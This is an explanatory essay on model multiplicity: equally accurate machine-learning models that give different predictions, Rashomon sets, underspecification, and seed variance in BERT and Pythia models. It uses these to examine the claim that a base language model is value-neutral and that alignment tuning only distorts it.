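# Model multiplicity and the idea of a value-neutral, most accurate model

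## The claim that one model is both most accurate and neutral

In machine learning, a model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into a prediction. Several models can predict equally well on the same task but treat particular cases differently or reach their predictions in different ways. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It matters outside the field because it seems to contradict the common belief that each prediction task has one most accurate model, which a developer can find without making any value judgments. A version of this belief appears in public arguments about chatbots, where critics accuse companies of taking a system that reflected its data and changing it to suit their own politics.

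### How a developer trains and tests a model

Suppose a bank wants to know which loan applicants will fail to repay. It has records of 10,000 past loans. (All figures in this example are invented.) Each record gives the borrower's income, debts and years in the current job, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The bank wants a function that takes the first three items and returns a probability of default.

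The belief in a single best model assumes that somebody has already chosen what to predict. A lender wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, but somebody must translate this into a narrower question, such as whether the applicant is likely to default, before any modelling starts. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) notes this step but sets it aside and considers only the models that could answer the narrower question.

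The function contains adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how much each item counts. The program first sets them to random values, so its first predictions are worthless. It then improves them using the loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a borrower defaulted and the model had put the chance of default at 80%, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it had put the chance at 10%, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The program averages the loss over a batch of loans and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower that average. It then moves every weight a little in that direction and repeats the process thousands of times.

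A flexible function can nearly memorise the loans used to fit it, so a low loss on those loans is little evidence that it will predict other loans well. The bank therefore keeps 2,000 of its records out of training as a test set. It counts a probability of 50% or more as a prediction of default and compares the predictions with what happened. If 1,760 of the 2,000 are right, the model's estimated accuracy is 88%. A chance error of around 0.7 percentage points is normal with a test set of this size, and Black and colleagues stress that a developer cannot know how a model performs on every possible applicant. They count two models as equally accurate when the gap between them makes no practical difference, as with scores of 97.8989 and 97.8990.

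In practice the bank will fit many functions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) lists some of the choices that lead to different ones: the dataset, the features (the columns of the record), the class of model, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step). The bank also chooses a random seed, a number from which the computer generates the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order in which it goes through the loans. If the bank changes only the seed, from 1 to 2, training will usually end at different weights. To choose among the candidates, developers often use cross-validation, which that paper also uses to find its best model. The bank could split its 8,000 training loans into five parts, fit a candidate on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until it has used each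 part once for scoring. It would then test the candidate with the best average score on the 2,000 loans it had set aside.

### How a developer makes a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in much the same way on different data. The input is a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is small when that probability was high. Training this way on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce three more questions, as might appear on a web forum. In a 2023 interview recorded in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that the base model contains knowledge but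 is not easy to use. He said OpenAI therefore shows people two outputs, asks which is better, and uses their preferences to train the model further by reinforcement learning (training by reward). This is one form of alignment tuning, the later training that shapes how a language model behaves. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, on the preference judgements, and it then scores answers in place of the human raters. They can also train the language model directly on written examples of good answers, or have a model grade answers against written principles.

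The two stages have different standards of success. In base model training, each prediction has a right answer, which is the next token in the text. In tuning, the standard is what a rater preferred, or what the person who wrote an example or a principle thought was good.

### The argument in five steps

That contrast makes it tempting to see a chatbot's history as facts first and values afterwards. Spelled out, the thought runs like this:

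1. For a given task, one model is the most accurate.
2. Which model that is depends on facts, not values.
3. So choosing it requires no value choice.
4. A base model is such a model, or close to it.
5. So alignment tuning can only move it away, towards the developer's values.

The full chain is a reconstruction. People assert parts of it, often without noticing the others, and few would defend all five steps if they saw the full list. Listing them together is still useful, because anyone who complains that tuning *distorts* a model assumes that an undistorted model exists, and steps 1 to 4 are the most natural account of where that model comes from.

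Step 2 relies on counting. Once the bank has settled the target, the test loans and the scoring rule, the count determines whether one model beats another, whatever the loan officer's politics. Step 3 depends on defining a value choice as one whose justification requires a judgement about what or who matters, not only about what is true. If there is a single winner, "it predicts best" fully explains why the bank uses that model. If two models tie, the same explanation fits both, so the bank needs another reason or must choose at random. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which deals with models for clinical decisions, accepts that selecting a single best model would not be arbitrary, since that model does as well as it can by its own measure of success. But the paper disputes that there is a single best model, and holds that several equally good ones exist.

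The inference to step 5 relies on the idea that any change to the most accurate model makes it less accurate. But a model can become less accurate in many ways, so the argument also needs a reason why tuning would move it towards the developer's values. The reason would have to be that the facts have already fully determined the base model, so anything that changes it further must be something other than fact. The whole inference depends on step 4. If the base model is not the most accurate one, tuning might make it more accurate, or move it from one set of values to another.

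The argument's second weakness is its use of the word "neutral". In the first three steps, a model is neutral if nobody had to make a value choice to select it. People who complain that chatbots aren't neutral usually mean that the answers favour one side. An engineer could select, on purely factual grounds, the model that best predicts the next sentence of a party newspaper, and its output would be as partisan as the newspaper.

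### Who relies on which steps

Practitioners who select models on accuracy alone rely on steps 1 to 3, mostly by habit. Black and colleagues call this the default procedure in many deployment settings and say it assumes that accuracy is the main measure of how good a model is, and that the most accurate models for a task do not differ in any way that matters. They trace the second assumption to the theory of the Bayes-optimal predictor, which gives the true probability of each outcome given the available inputs and is in general unique. It is easy to suppose from this that the best model a team can actually build must also be unique, or nearly so. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* describes the same practice: those who deploy a model typically choose one, commonly without considering other, equally valid options. This practice is only indirect evidence of what they believe,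 though, since a hospital that installs the most accurate model may have no view about uniqueness and may simply need a model.

Engineers who speak of an "alignment tax" rely on part of step 5. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the tax as the pre-trained model's score on a set of general tests minus the same model's score after safety training. A model that drops from 70 points to 67 has a tax of 3. The base model is thus the standard of comparison, and any drop below its score counts as a loss from tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and includes in its definition of a "safety tax" the claim that tuning on safety data will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance, which is close to the "can only" of step 5.

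These engineers, however, mean lost ability, such as worse problem solving or worse code. They need not think that the base model was neutral, and Sun and colleagues plainly do not, since they warn that language models without explicit alignment may produce toxic or biased text. They also propose a way to reduce the loss, by removing from each safety update the part that would interfere with general abilities. Their experiments apply safety training to "Instruct" models, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the starting point was not a raw base model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) further blurs the line between base models and aligned ones. It too uses the term "safety tax", and includes the difficulty of implementing a technique in that tax, but its own technique adds synthetic text to the data of the *first* training stage to shape how the model will later behave. Somebody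 who works this way can hardly regard a base model as untouched by developers' aims.

Politicians and AI executives who say that developers build ideology into chatbots come closest to steps 4 and 5. Elon Musk is the clearest case. In April 2023 he announced a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT" and said that OpenAI's chatbot "is being trained to be politically correct", as Fortune (2023) reported. That same month, according to a Washington Post passage reprinted by Social Media Today, he described OpenAI as "training the AI to lie" through human feedback that taught it "not to say what the data actually demands that it say". This is very close to arguing that the data determine one answer, which a model fitted to them would give if human feedback didn't interfere. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk warned against making an AI politically correct, "meaning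 it says things that it doesn't believe", which assumes that the system believes something before anyone tampers with it.

Others make weaker claims. In the 2023 interview, quoted by New Atlas, Altman named the bias of the human raters as the most worrying. That places a danger in the tuning stage without implying that the earlier stage was free of bias. The 2025 executive order in which President Trump said that chatbots must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", quoted in Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), assumes that neutrality is attainable, but not that models start out neutral. Vice President JD Vance's warning of December 2026 that AI's creators "will embed their worldview" in every response, reported in Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), doesn't imply this either, since a worldview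 can enter at either stage. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) named changing the training data as the most obvious way to inject preferences, and human feedback after training as another. A critic who thinks that developers slant the data denies step 4.

Musk has also denied that the most accurate model is neutral. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained that Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, was giving "woke" answers, Musk explained that xAI had trained it on the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense" (Lee, 2025, *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*). If he is right, the slant is in the data, and a model that fits the data will be slanted too. To remove the slant, a developer has to choose different text or tune the model afterwards, and must have some idea of what an unslanted answer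 would look like.

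## Equally accurate models that give different predictions

By 2001, statisticians had reason to doubt that each task has one most accurate model. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, considered choosing five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, an equation that multiplies each variable by a number and adds up the results. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five. An analyst normally keeps the choice with the smallest error, but Breiman pointed out that many others usually have errors within 1% of the smallest. He illustrated this with three equations. The first and second have no variables in common, and the first and third share only one, so an analyst who wanted to know which variables matter would get three different answers. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident.

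He had seen the same thing with other kinds of model. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions) with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with random starting weights each time. The 100 runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

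Breiman worried about explanation because, if many equations fit equally well, an analyst can't tell which one describes how the data came about. Rudin (2025) draws the same implication in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. A bank that only wants predictions could ignore this problem when equations with different variables give every applicant the same answer, but not when their answers differ.

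### The Rashomon set

Later researchers turned Breiman's observation into a definition. Take a class of models H, such as all linear rules that use the bank's three items, and a loss L. Take a reference model h₀, normally the best one found, and a margin ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss exceeds that of the reference model by no more than the margin:

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε }

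If the loss is the error rate, the bank's best model errs on 12% of loans, and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 13%. Changing the class, loss or dataset changes the set. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure the loss on the training data, arguing that their models are simple and do about as well on new cases. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* measures the loss on the test set.

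Black and colleagues distinguish two ways in which equally accurate models can differ. Procedural multiplicity means that the models differ in their internals, such as the inputs they use, and predictive multiplicity means that they give different predictions for the same case. Black and colleagues cite two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every applicant in the data, although gender explained one model's decisions and income and tax payments explained the other's. Models that give different predictions must also differ internally, but this example shows that the reverse isn't true.

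### Counting the disagreements

Suppose two models each misjudge 10 of 100 loan applicants. If they misjudge the same 10, they agree about everybody, since there are only two possible predictions. If they share six errors, they disagree about 8 applicants. If they share none, they disagree about 20, and each model is right about 10 of those. Both models are 90% accurate in all three cases, so their accuracy only sets an upper limit of 20 applicants on how much they can disagree.

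Marx and colleagues prove more generally that the share of predictions on which the best model and a rival disagree is at most twice the best model's error rate, plus ε. With an error rate of 10% and an ε of one percentage point, the limit is 21%. When models are nearly always right, the limit is very low. Breiman mentions a system that misread 0.7% of handwritten digits, and two systems with that error rate could disagree on at most 1.4% of them. On a task like that, believing in a single best model does little harm even if the belief is false.

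Marx and colleagues then define two measures that compare the model the developer would normally deploy with the other models in the Rashomon set. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to another model in the set. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy, and often much larger, because different models can change the predictions for different people.

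Their simplest example has 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. The outcome is positive when exactly one of the features is present, and 25 cases fall into each of the four possible combinations. A linear rule gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present and compares the total with a threshold. Such a rule can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 cases. Four rules achieve this, each failing on a different combination. Any two of them differ on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Every case gets a positive prediction from some of the rules and a negative one from others, so ambiguity is 100%. The four rules are exactly tied, with ε at zero, and adding cases in the same proportions would not break the tie. A developer could break it only by changing the problem, for instance by allowing a rule that checks whether exactly one feature is present, which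 would get all 100 cases right.

Ambiguity and discrepancy both count yes-or-no predictions, which can exaggerate a conflict. In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) give the example of two models that assign probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and so give opposite answers at a cut-off of 0.5 although they hardly differ. They propose a measure, Rashomon capacity, that uses the probabilities themselves. For one person, it takes the probabilities that all models in the set assign and finds the central value from which they diverge least on average. It measures divergence with the Kullback–Leibler formula, which expresses in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. The average depends on how much weight each model gets, so the measure uses the weights that make this average largest, then raises 2 to the power of the result.

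For a yes-or-no question, the capacity is 1 if all models give the same probability, and 2 if one model is certain of yes and another is certain of no. For the pair at 0.49 and 0.51, it is practically 1. For two models at 0.85 and 0.10, it is about 1.37, but for three models at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, it is only about 1.01, so a larger set of models doesn't necessarily have more conflict. Hsu and Calmon concede that the number can look small even when the probabilities are far apart, and they recommend measuring conflict in both ways. That makes sense for the bank, which has to grant or refuse each loan and so can still treat two applicants with almost equal scores in opposite ways.

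### Why a test rarely finds the winner

A small lead in test score is mostly luck, so it gives the bank little reason to prefer the model with the highest score. Suppose that two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 test cases. They score the same on the other 900, so the lead depends only on the 100 cases where they disagree. If the models are equally good, each of those cases is like a coin toss that decides which model gets it right. The lead then has a standard error of √100, or 10 cases, which is one percentage point. A lead of one point means that one model won 55 of the 100 tosses, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. If the models' true accuracy differed by 0.1 points, the bank would need about 400,000 test cases for that gap to equal two standard errors.

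Developers usually compare more than two models, which makes luck matter more, because the top scorer among many is likely to be one that did well by chance. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* reports a simulation in which half of the cases were easy and the outcome of the other half was in effect a coin toss. No model's expected accuracy on such data can exceed 75%, yet the best of 10,000 decision trees scored 78.2% on the 2,000 test cases. The three extra points were due to chance, but a developer who didn't know how the data had been generated could easily have mistaken them for predictive ability.

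In practice, a developer can seldom establish which model is the most accurate, even if there is one. Researchers therefore work with a margin, ε. It matters who sets ε and on what grounds, and usually whoever does the measuring sets it. Marx and colleagues want the margin to be wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use, because a model that is slightly behind on the training data may do better later. They suggest deriving ε from confidence intervals, so that it reflects the developer's uncertainty. Hsu and Calmon do much the same, and note that such a margin normally shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so four times the data would halve it.

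Black and colleagues ignore gaps in accuracy that make no practical difference, and add that the size of such a gap may depend on the context. A margin chosen on practical grounds doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Somebody has to decide how many additional mistakes are too few to matter, and a gap of 0.1 percentage points means one more mistake for a small lender making 1,000 loans but 1,000 more for a national programme screening a million patients. The statistical approach also requires somebody to choose a confidence level.

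Some published margins are hard to defend on either ground. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* sets ε at 0.1 for its main experiments. Its best model for predicting whether somebody has a job was right 77.6% of the time, so any model above 67.6% could count as comparable. That margin is roughly twenty times the standard error of a test on 7,000 people, which is about half a percentage point. Some of the disagreement in such a set may therefore be between better and worse models. Marx and colleagues instead compute their measures for every value of ε and plot the results, so that readers can see how much depends on the margin. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that measured disagreement also varied considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models counted as competitors.

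### How much real models disagree

The best-known figures come from recidivism prediction, where a model estimates whether somebody will offend again. Marx and colleagues used eight datasets with between 5,380 and 114,522 records each, and linear rules with around 20 features. They used a solver to search directly for the rule with the fewest errors, instead of training rules in the usual way, so that any competing rules they found could not be explained by careless fitting. To measure discrepancy, the solver searched all linear rules within the margin for the one that agreed least with the best rule. To measure ambiguity, it found the most accurate rule that gave each person the opposite prediction, and checked whether that rule was within the margin.

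One of the datasets contains the criminal records that ProPublica journalists used in 2016 to investigate COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The best linear rule for predicting rearrest misclassified 32.7% of the training cases and 33.4% of the test cases. With a margin of one percentage point, a single rival rule changed 17% of the predictions, and ambiguity was 44%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Adding a second criterion, the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, still left 102 rules that were within the margin and within 1% of the best on that measure.

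These figures are worst cases. The 44% includes everyone for whom the solver could construct even one rule that gave them a different prediction, and most developers would never come across such rules. Marx and colleagues also used a more ordinary procedure, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions (a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) with different penalties on large weights. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. These smaller figures measure how many predictions would change in one kind of routine refitting, while the larger ones measure how many the accuracy requirement leaves open.

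Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, report less worrying results. They studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, with data on 17,542 releases and 43 features for each. The models had to predict whether the person would commit a new crime within five years and go back to prison for it. The researchers built scoring rules with whole-number weights, required that a worse record never lower the score, and searched for rules with similar error rates across groups. Ten runs with different seeds produced 78 rules within a 1% margin, which they tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Predictive multiplicity was fairly low. Two rules picked at random gave a person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people. The weights varied widely from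 rule to rule, however, so procedural multiplicity was high.

The rules could have agreed much less. Singh and Castillo prove a lower bound on average agreement for a given error rate, which is reached when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible over the cases. For 78 rules that each get 35% of cases wrong, roughly the test error of Singh and Castillo's basic scoring rules, the bound is about 54%. Actual agreement was far higher because the rules mostly made the same mistakes, so high agreement is no sign that the predictions are right. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) makes the general point that models can agree and all be wrong.

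When the Catalan rules conflicted, the person's score was on average close to the threshold, much as in Hsu and Calmon's example of 0.49 and 0.51. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the rules produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, this policy wrongly labelled as future recidivists 28% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43% under the basic rules. However, it missed 31% of those who returned, compared with 17% under the basic rules.

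The results of the two recidivism studies are closer than their headline figures suggest, because those figures measure different things. In Catalonia, an average pair of rules disagreed about 9% of people, while the 17% in the COMPAS data is the disagreement with the most different competing rule the solver could find. At least one of the 78 Catalan rules gave a dissenting prediction for about 30% of people, compared with 44% when Marx and colleagues searched all linear rules. Singh and Castillo say that their extra requirements may have excluded some dissenting rules, and that a pool of 78 can't show whether some other acceptable rule would change a particular person's prediction.

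The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document, among other things, "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons", which overall test accuracy doesn't provide. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes a *conflict ratio* to help meet this requirement. The ratio is the share of models in the Rashomon set that are in the minority about a given person. If 70 of 100 models predict that an applicant will repay and 30 predict default, the ratio is 0.3. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The developer would keep a small number of alternative models, and whoever uses the system would pass cases with a high ratio to a human. For a whole dataset, the paper reports the share of people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level, so that a case where one model in 500 disagrees need not count as much as an even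 split.

The paper acknowledges that its advice to users goes beyond what the Act requires, and that the Act doesn't explain how to choose the "specific persons". A more basic objection is that a conflict ratio measures whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct, and the Catalan rules show that a wrong prediction can be very stable. A loan officer could still use the ratio to see which decisions depend on the choice of model.

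Checking for conflicting predictions also takes little computation. On the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees were enough to find them for 48% of people, while an algorithm that listed all of the more than two million sparse trees within the margin found them for 52%. By contrast, Marx and colleagues found only 10% with 1,100 regressions, where an exhaustive search found 44%, probably because they varied only the penalties, while the later study also varied each tree's training data.

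### Where the disagreement comes from

Noise is the source of multiplicity that developers can do least about. Two borrowers with the same income, debts and years in the job may differ in whether they repay, perhaps because one of them falls ill. No function of those three items can predict both outcomes correctly. If about half of such borrowers default, predicting default for all of them is about as accurate as predicting it for none, so equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result that more noise tends to mean a larger Rashomon set. The error rates of around a third suggest that recidivism is a noisy outcome in this sense.

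A shortage of data adds to the problem because the trained model then depends on which records happened to be available. In the simulation with the coin-toss cases, trees that all learned from the same sample behaved alike even where the outcome was pure chance, so the researchers missed much of the conflict. The conflict appeared when each tree learned from a fresh sample. Few developers can collect fresh data for every model, but they can draw many samples with replacement from the data they have, a technique called bootstrapping. In the simulation, 200 trees trained this way came close to the true conflict ratios. In the employment data, too, trees that shared one training sample had the fewest conflicts. A company that retrains on the same data with a new seed and finds little change may therefore be wrong to conclude that its predictions are stable.

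The choice of features and model class also affects multiplicity. If income and debts carry much of the same information about default, a model that relies on income can be about as accurate as one that relies on debts. This happened with Breiman's five-variable equations. A class that is too simple for the task can also produce ties, as the linear rules did in the example with four combinations. But a more flexible class may increase disagreement between models. Black and colleagues argue that flexible models are often more accurate but have higher variance, meaning that small changes in the data or in the random settings alter the result more. They illustrate this with a straight boundary that classifies about 75% of points correctly and a winding one that reaches 92%. The winding boundary passes close to more points, so a slight shift changes more predictions. This is compatible with the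 limit that Marx and colleagues proved. Higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible disagreement, but actual disagreement can still rise if it was far below the maximum before.

Finally, randomness in training can produce equally accurate models that disagree. Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of this randomness in neural networks: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They trained 100 networks for each setting, on tabular data and images, varying one source while holding the other two fixed. Varying the starting weights often spread accuracy more widely, so fewer networks fell within the margin, but those that did often disagreed more about individual cases. Varying the data order or dropout generally left more networks within the margin, and these were more consistent. The number of good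 models is therefore a poor guide to how much they conflict. Even networks that gave the same prediction could base it on different inputs.

Unlike noise and scarce data, a random seed reflects nothing about the borrowers or what the bank knows of them. If the bank changes its seed from 1 to 2 and an applicant's prediction switches from repayment to default, nothing about the applicant explains the change.

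## Equal test accuracy and different behaviour in new conditions

A model's accuracy on a test set taken from the bank's records is an estimate of how well it will do on people like the bank's past customers. Suppose the bank has two equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on debts, which agree about almost everybody in those records. The bank then opens a branch next to a teaching hospital, where many young doctors have high incomes and large student debts. The first model predicts that these doctors will repay and the second that they will default, and the old records contain too few such people to show which is right.

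D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. They apply the term to a whole pipeline, meaning the data, the class of models and the procedure for training and testing. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models, all members of the Rashomon set, that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. This does no harm if the models also behave alike in use. If they don't, the pipeline may return a model that works badly in use even though another model with the same test accuracy would work well.

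D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of epidemics that has two unknowns: how many people an infected person infects per day, and how many days that person stays infectious. In the first weeks, when almost everyone is still susceptible, only the growth rate can be estimated from case numbers. It equals the first number minus the reciprocal of the second. In an invented example, 1.25 infections a day for 1 day and 0.3 infections a day for 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.25 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 2% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 53%. When they fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value at which the program started its search.

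### Conflicting data and wrong targets

A model can also fail in new conditions because its training data conflict with its intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions thought to be cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the test. The models that score best will therefore all use the marks and have the same weakness on unmarked photographs, and retraining with a new seed won't fix it. When the problem is underspecification instead, some of the top-scoring models may work well in new conditions, but their test scores don't distinguish them from the others.

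Choosing the wrong target is another, separate mistake. A model could predict perfectly, at every branch, who will miss a payment in the first year and still fail to identify who will repay in full. Underspecification can occur even when the target is exactly what the bank wants to know.

### Fifty copies of one image classifier

To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed, and checked that the copies had nearly the same accuracy. They then ran stress tests, which probe a model with specially chosen inputs. A stress test may compare accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types, use data from a new source or of poorer quality, or alter a single input to check whether the output changes as it should. If all the copies do equally badly on a stress test, the data may be at fault. If their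 results vary widely, accuracy on the ordinary test does not determine how a model behaves on the stress test.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Because the test has 50,000 images, random sampling would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not predict its score on the pixelated images, so picking the top scorer would not have given a developer better accuracy on them. The spread depended on the type of damage, and was 0.3 points when the researchers changed only the brightness.

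The copies also disagreed more about individual images in new conditions. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. ObjectNet covers only 113 of the ImageNet categories, so a fairer comparison is with ordinary images from those categories, on which the copies disagreed 24.5% of the time. Part of the increase reflects more mistakes. The copies mislabelled 24% of all ordinary images and 74% of ObjectNet images, so disagreement rose roughly in proportion to errors. The pixelated images are better evidence of underspecification, because the copies differed in their accuracy on them, and not only in which images they got wrong.

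More training data did not remove the problem. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, did better than ResNet-50 on all of these tests, but its copies varied more on low-contrast images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8 for ResNet-50. They varied more even though they shared the first stage of training and differed only in the second.

Medical models showed similar differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the copies' performance varied more than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against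 3,712 in the standard test, but the extra variation was still unlikely to be chance in a statistical check that allowed for the smaller sample. The evidence from a model for skin conditions was weaker, because sampling noise could explain most of the variation between copies in accuracy for particular skin types.

Because some of the equally accurate models behave well, a developer can in principle require good behaviour without giving up test accuracy. In another experiment, a model predicted kidney injury from hospital records. Its copies relied to different degrees on the time of day of each entry, which may reflect staff routines more than the state of the patient's kidneys. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time stamps predicted just as well. But the developer has to think of the requirement first and then build a test for it. Copies that did well on one stress test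 were frequently no better than average on the next, so one test is often a poor substitute for another.

### Language models trained more than once

D'Amour and colleagues also trained five copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same text, and then trained each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender stereotypes, they took sentences about many professions, such as doctor, and compared each one's similarity scores with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. They then correlated the difference between the two scores with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignored gender would have a correlation of about zero. The correlations for the 100 models ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models were about equally good at the task. The more accurate models were at most slightly more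 stereotyped.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, found an even wider range in 25 copies of a smaller BERT, which differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training text. When the copies had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, their accuracy varied little (62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points), but the correlation between their answers and occupational gender statistics ran from 0.1 to 0.7. The same training text could therefore produce either a strong stereotype or a weak one. Sellam and colleagues conclude that researchers should distinguish claims about one trained copy from claims about the procedure that produced it. They also trained each copy a little further on text with "he" and "she" randomly swapped, which lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

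BERT fills in missing words, while *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict the next token, like those behind chatbots. It covers 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (another name for weights). The paper reports that training was largely stable, and that models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and learned in similar phases. The exceptions were two of the ten models at the largest size, which had sudden jumps in loss during training and ended up less accurate.

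The models agreed much less about individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two science tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. If the models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer about 62% of the time.

Gender-bias scores also varied considerably between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to unreliable tests, which are often short and contain badly written items. The same caution applies to the BERT results, since the pronoun test covers only 60 occupations. However, Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on top of each copy and found that differences between the copies accounted for much of the variation. This suggests that the seed did change something in the model, though "gender bias" may be too broad a term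 for that change.

### What to expect of larger models

Larger models may differ less from one another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five copies of each Pythia model gave to the next token. The copies first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that models that fitted the source of their text perfectly would all be identical. The larger models' convergence is the best evidence here for a single best model, but it was uneven. Copies agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they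 ended training further apart than they began.

It is also easier to predict whether a larger model will acquire a given ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last layers of two Qwen models at random with 80 different seeds and retrained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. The copies of the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, split into two groups. The first failed to answer in the right format, and the second scored at least as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all copies were in the second group. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities also appear suddenly and at random moments during the training of Pythia models. A larger model is more reliable on a given task, but there will probably be harder tasks at the edge of its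 abilities, where success could again depend on the seed.

Models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in what they are able to learn next. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the coordinates, so they had to infer the map from the statements. Each model was then trained to calculate the angle between two lines that connect cities. In this second stage, the four cities in each question were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the stress test mixed the two. The final losses from the first stage were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models' accuracy could be explained by chance. Only two of the 27 models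 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did well.

Yang and Park also tried training weak models to imitate a strong model's next-token probabilities, but the weak models still failed on mixed questions. They improved only when the researchers copied the strong model's internal representation of the cities. The same method also worked on a different task in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. However, the 278 models are tiny and learned an artificial language, so the sevenfold range is not an estimate for chatbots.

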